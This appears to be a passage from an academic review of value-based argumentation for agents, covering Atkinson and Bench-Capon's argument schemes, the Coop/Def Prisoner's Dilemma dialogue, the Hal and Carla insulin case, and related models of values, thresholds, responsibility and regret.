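| Dominance | For every p, the action's expected utility is at least as high as any alternative's |
| Positive expected utility | The action's expected utility is never below zero, whatever p is |
| Probable compliance | The action's expected utility is at least as high as the best alternative's when p is on the right side of the crossover |

An argument from dominance is the strongest, since it holds whatever the others do. An argument from probable compliance needs some evidence about them. An argument from positive expected utility is weak because it doesn't compare actions, so it can support one even if an alternative is better for every p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a player gives the other player's money a weight of 0.5, cooperating never scores below 1 and defecting never scores below 0, so the scheme supports both. The result also depends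 on where the modeller sets zero. If zero were receiving no money rather than the payoff from mutual defection, no action could score below zero on money alone.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon give this scheme a limited role. When an agent wants to reach a state because a more valuable action becomes possible there, the scheme lets it answer the objection that getting there does harm. The agent must still admit that it may be passing up something better.

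Five critical questions go with the schemes:

1. Are all the listed values relevant?
2. Does the argument leave out a relevant value?
3. Does any value have too much weight?
4. Does any value have too little weight?
5. Can the agent assume that p lies in the required range?

The fifth question applies only to probable compliance. None of the questions can be used to challenge the joint actions or the expected utilities, because these follow from the map, the values and the weights, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the map as settled by this stage. A critic who thinks the worst case very unlikely, or who expects p to differ from one action to another, therefore has no question to ask.

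Someone accused of giving a value too much weight can reply that a lower weight would lead to the same conclusion. For example, if guilt has a weight of 1, cooperation dominates as long as the other player's money has a weight of at least 1/3, so a speaker who began with 0.5 can lower it to 1/3 without changing the advice.

### Coop and Def

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the schemes with a dialogue between Coop, who favours cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Def, who favours defecting. Coop and Def agree on the map, so they argue only about values, weights and p.

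Def first argues from dominance that defecting is always better if the player's own money is the only value. Coop replies with the second critical question and proposes the other player's money as a missing value. Coop could also have proposed guilt or the other player's self-esteem, since defecting can set back either. With a weight of 0.5 on the other player's money, the player should now cooperate if p is below 0.67.

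Def could deny that the other player's money matters, or could introduce the player's self-esteem, which cooperating puts at risk. Def could also use the fifth question and deny that p is below 0.67. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon think the best tactic is to argue that a weight of 0.5 is too high, because this shows how far the weight must fall before the advice changes. Even a compromise weight of 0.35 would help Def, because the crossover would drop to about 0.3 and Coop would have to show that the other player is at least 70% likely to defect.

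In the dialogue, Def proposes a weight of 0.25, at which defection dominates again. Coop insists on 0.5 and adds guilt, also weighted at 0.5. Cooperation now dominates, but only just, because both actions score 3 if the other player is certain to cooperate. With any lower weight for guilt, defecting would be better when the other player is likely enough to cooperate.

If Def refused to count guilt, Coop could fall back on positive expected utility and say that cooperating at least does no harm. Coop could also defend the claim that p is low by pointing out that game theory recommends defection.

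### Who sets the weights?

The moves open to Coop and Def depend on what kind of dialogue they are having. In persuasion, the person being persuaded decides the values and weights. The other speaker can suggest values and question weights but cannot impose either. In the sample dialogue Def is trying to persuade Coop, so Coop can refuse the lower weight. If Coop were trying to persuade Def, Def could dismiss the other player's money as irrelevant, and the discussion would make no progress.

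In deliberation, a group must decide together, and no member has the final say. Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect the group to include the values that each member proposes and to compromise on their weights. If one member rejects a value, the others must first persuade that member to recognise it.

The group can agree on an action without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose each member gives the player's own money a weight of 1, the other player's money a weight of w, and guilt a weight of g. Cooperation then dominates whenever w is at least 0.25 and 3w + g is at least 2. If one member chooses w = 0.6 and g = 0.7, and another chooses w = 0.4 and g = 1, then 3w + g is 2.5 for the first and 2.2 for the second, so both should cooperate whatever p is. Any average of their weights gives the same result. A third member who chose w = 0.3 and g = 0.5 would favour cooperating only if p were below 0.25,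 and the group would then have to argue about the weights or about p.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon do not say how a group should reach its compromise. Averaging members' weights would reward those who exaggerate. It would also treat weights as comparable between people, but a weight of 1 means only that the value is that person's most important, so two people who both give guilt a weight of 1 may not care about it equally.

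### Selfish weights give selfish advice

An argument of this kind shows which values and weights a decision depends on, so people who dislike the decision can see what to challenge. The decision may still be a bad one, because an action is dominant only given a particular agent's weights. For example, an agent that cares only about its own money has a sound argument for defecting.

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already distinguished two senses of "ought". What an agent prudentially ought to do depends only on its own interests, while what it morally ought to do also depends on the interests of others it affects. Their example is a case legal writers had debated. Hal and Carla are diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he takes Carla's from her house without permission. Carla will need it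 later and will also die unless somebody replaces it. Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla. Christie replied that a penniless Hal could also take it, since nobody should die because of poverty, and concluded that Hal has no duty to pay even if he can.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the case with two values, life and freedom. Losing money counts as losing freedom because it leaves a person less able to act. They assume everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, and compare five orderings Hal might use.

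| Ordering | Hal's ranking, highest first | Status of an action it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | Both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | Obligatory |
| Self-interested | Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's freedom | Excusable |
| Selfish | Hal's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's life, Carla's freedom | Prudent, but wrong if no other ordering justifies it |
| Noble | Carla's life, Hal's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's freedom | Praiseworthy |
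| Sacrificial | Carla's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's life, Hal's freedom | Beyond what morality requires |

Hal does not know whether Carla can afford more insulin, so he needs a justification that holds either way. If he has money, he should take the insulin and compensate her. Carla might die if he keeps his money, and only the selfish ordering ranks his freedom above her life. If he has no money, he risks either killing Carla by taking the insulin or dying needlessly by leaving it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it excusable. To rule it out in both situations, Hal would have to rank Carla's freedom above his own life, which they think is too much to ask.

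Weights can express the same dispute over compensation. Suppose each life has a weight of 1 and each person's freedom 0.3, and let p be the probability that Carla replaces the insulin herself. If Hal compensates her, the loss is 0.3. If he doesn't, the expected loss is 0.3p + (1 − p), which is never less than 0.3, so compensation dominates. Now suppose Hal gives his own life a weight of 1, his own freedom 0.8, Carla's life 0.5 and her freedom 0.3. The loss from compensating her is now 0.8, and the expected loss from keeping the money is never more than 0.5, so keeping it dominates. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the decent Hal differs from the selfish one only in his weights.

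Weighting also removes some moral detail, because a comparison of expected losses has no separate category for acts that are merely excusable. With equal weights for the two lives, taking the insulin dominates for a penniless Hal, since leaving it means a loss of 1 and taking it a loss of at most 1. The earlier analysis made taking it merely excusable, because Hal might save himself while causing Carla's death.

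### Where should an agent's values come from?

If the advice is only as good as the weights, a designer needs a way to choose acceptable values and an acceptable ordering. Morgan and Wyner report one way in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, which is to look at the ordering that prevails in the society where the agent will act. Societies develop different norms, so an agent acceptable in one might not be acceptable in another. Giving the agent a list of norms is not enough, because whoever writes the list cannot foresee every situation. The agent will sometimes have to break a norm, and it can use the values behind the norm to decide when.

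For example, drivers in Britain keep left, which promotes safety and helps traffic make progress. A driver who comes up behind a parked lorry can obey this rule only by stopping. Crossing to the right will get the car past if any oncoming driver stops in time, but will otherwise cause a head-on collision. Suppose safety has a weight of 1 and progress 0.001. Waiting scores −0.001. Crossing scores 0.001 if it succeeds and −1.001 if it fails, so it is better than waiting only if the probability of success is above 0.998. The driver should therefore normally wait if a car is approaching, but cross if the road is empty, because waiting would then delay the car without making anyone safer. Driving along the pavement would also get the car past the lorry, but it might endanger pedestrians.

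However, a prevailing ordering of values can be unjust. An agent that adopted the values of a slave-owning society would be acceptable to the slave owners. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2020) looks for a firmer basis by comparing what happens when designers follow consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, deontology, which uses rules, or virtue ethics, which considers the virtues that actions exemplify. The designer follows the theory, while the agent only has to behave in a way that people would consider ethical in a human being. A designer who gives an agent a utility function is therefore responsible for what the agent maximises.

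Bench-Capon tests the theories on a story that combines Aesop's ant and grasshopper with the Prodigal Son. In summer each agent can work or play. Work produces more than enough food for the winter. An agent that plays will starve unless a worker gives it food, so the choice depends on what others will do. A cautious agent will work, but one that prefers a short and pleasant life could reasonably play. Bench-Capon points out that nobody thought worse of Achilles for choosing glory and an early death. He accepts that preferences among values are subjective and turns to needs, which he thinks everyone shares.

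Bench-Capon borrows Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which people should satisfy basic needs before higher ones. Food is on the lowest of its five levels, sharing a feast is on the third, and solitary play is on the fourth or fifth. This gives a reason to work in summer that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. In winter, the hierarchy at first seems to require the worker to give up a feast to save a starving player. But the player chose to go without food, and helping would reward a choice to live off the worker. Bench-Capon therefore also considers what would happen to society if everyone followed a given rule. A hierarchy of needs also can't settle every conflict between people. If neither Hal nor Carla has money, both need the same insulin to stay alive, so their needs are on the same level.

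### Other ways to handle values and uncertainty

Morgan and Wyner's review of 57 articles cites the 2018 article as a study of whether several agents can cooperate to promote a value. Bench-Capon's account of ethical agents builds on the wider Liverpool work on practical reasoning.

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, cite Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2021 survey rather than the 2018 article. They object that the survey's model labels a whole transition with a value without showing which change in the world promotes it, and that it treats further promotion of a value as always worthwhile. For example, one beer may make someone happy, but eight will not.

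Their alternative uses weights as minimum standards. An agent sets a threshold for each value and scores every possible fact against each value. A fact is acceptable only if it meets all the thresholds, and the agent may take only actions that bring about acceptable facts. In one of their examples, the thresholds are 1 for the first value and 2 for the second, so a fact that scores 2 and 1 fails because its second score is too low. An agent can therefore refuse to trade one value for another, which a weighted sum does not allow.

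Wyner and colleagues' planner, however, doesn't choose between two acceptable plans, and each action has a fixed result, so uncertainty about other people doesn't arise. Each agent also sets its own thresholds, so a selfish agent could set ones that allow selfish actions. Wyner and colleagues say they are not trying to build a machine that finds the best moral position.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) addresses a question closer to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's but cites neither of them. In its example, a robot has five jobs to do in a shopping centre, where a customer might get in the way. The robot knows nothing about the customer's values or how rational the customer is. Parker and colleagues call an agent responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it while everyone else acted as they did. The agent has an excuse if, had the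 others acted differently, its choice would have turned out better than the alternative.

Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has an excuse for a bad result if no alternative to its strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. They also prove that an agent minimises its worst possible responsibility, ignoring excuses, by minimising its worst possible regret. Regret is how far the agent's result falls short of what it could have achieved given what the others did. There is always at least one strategy that meets both standards.

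The regret rule, which minimises the worst regret, can give an answer without the estimate of p that Atkinson and Bench-Capon's method needs. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with a weight of 0.5 on the other player's money. If the other player cooperates, a cooperator scores 3 but could have had 3.5 by defecting, a regret of 0.5. If the other player defects, a defector scores 0 but could have had 1 by cooperating, a regret of 1. Cooperating has the smaller worst regret, so the player should cooperate. But with two actions and two possible responses, the rule always leads to the same choice as setting p at 0.5, so the player acts as if the other were equally likely to cooperate or defect.
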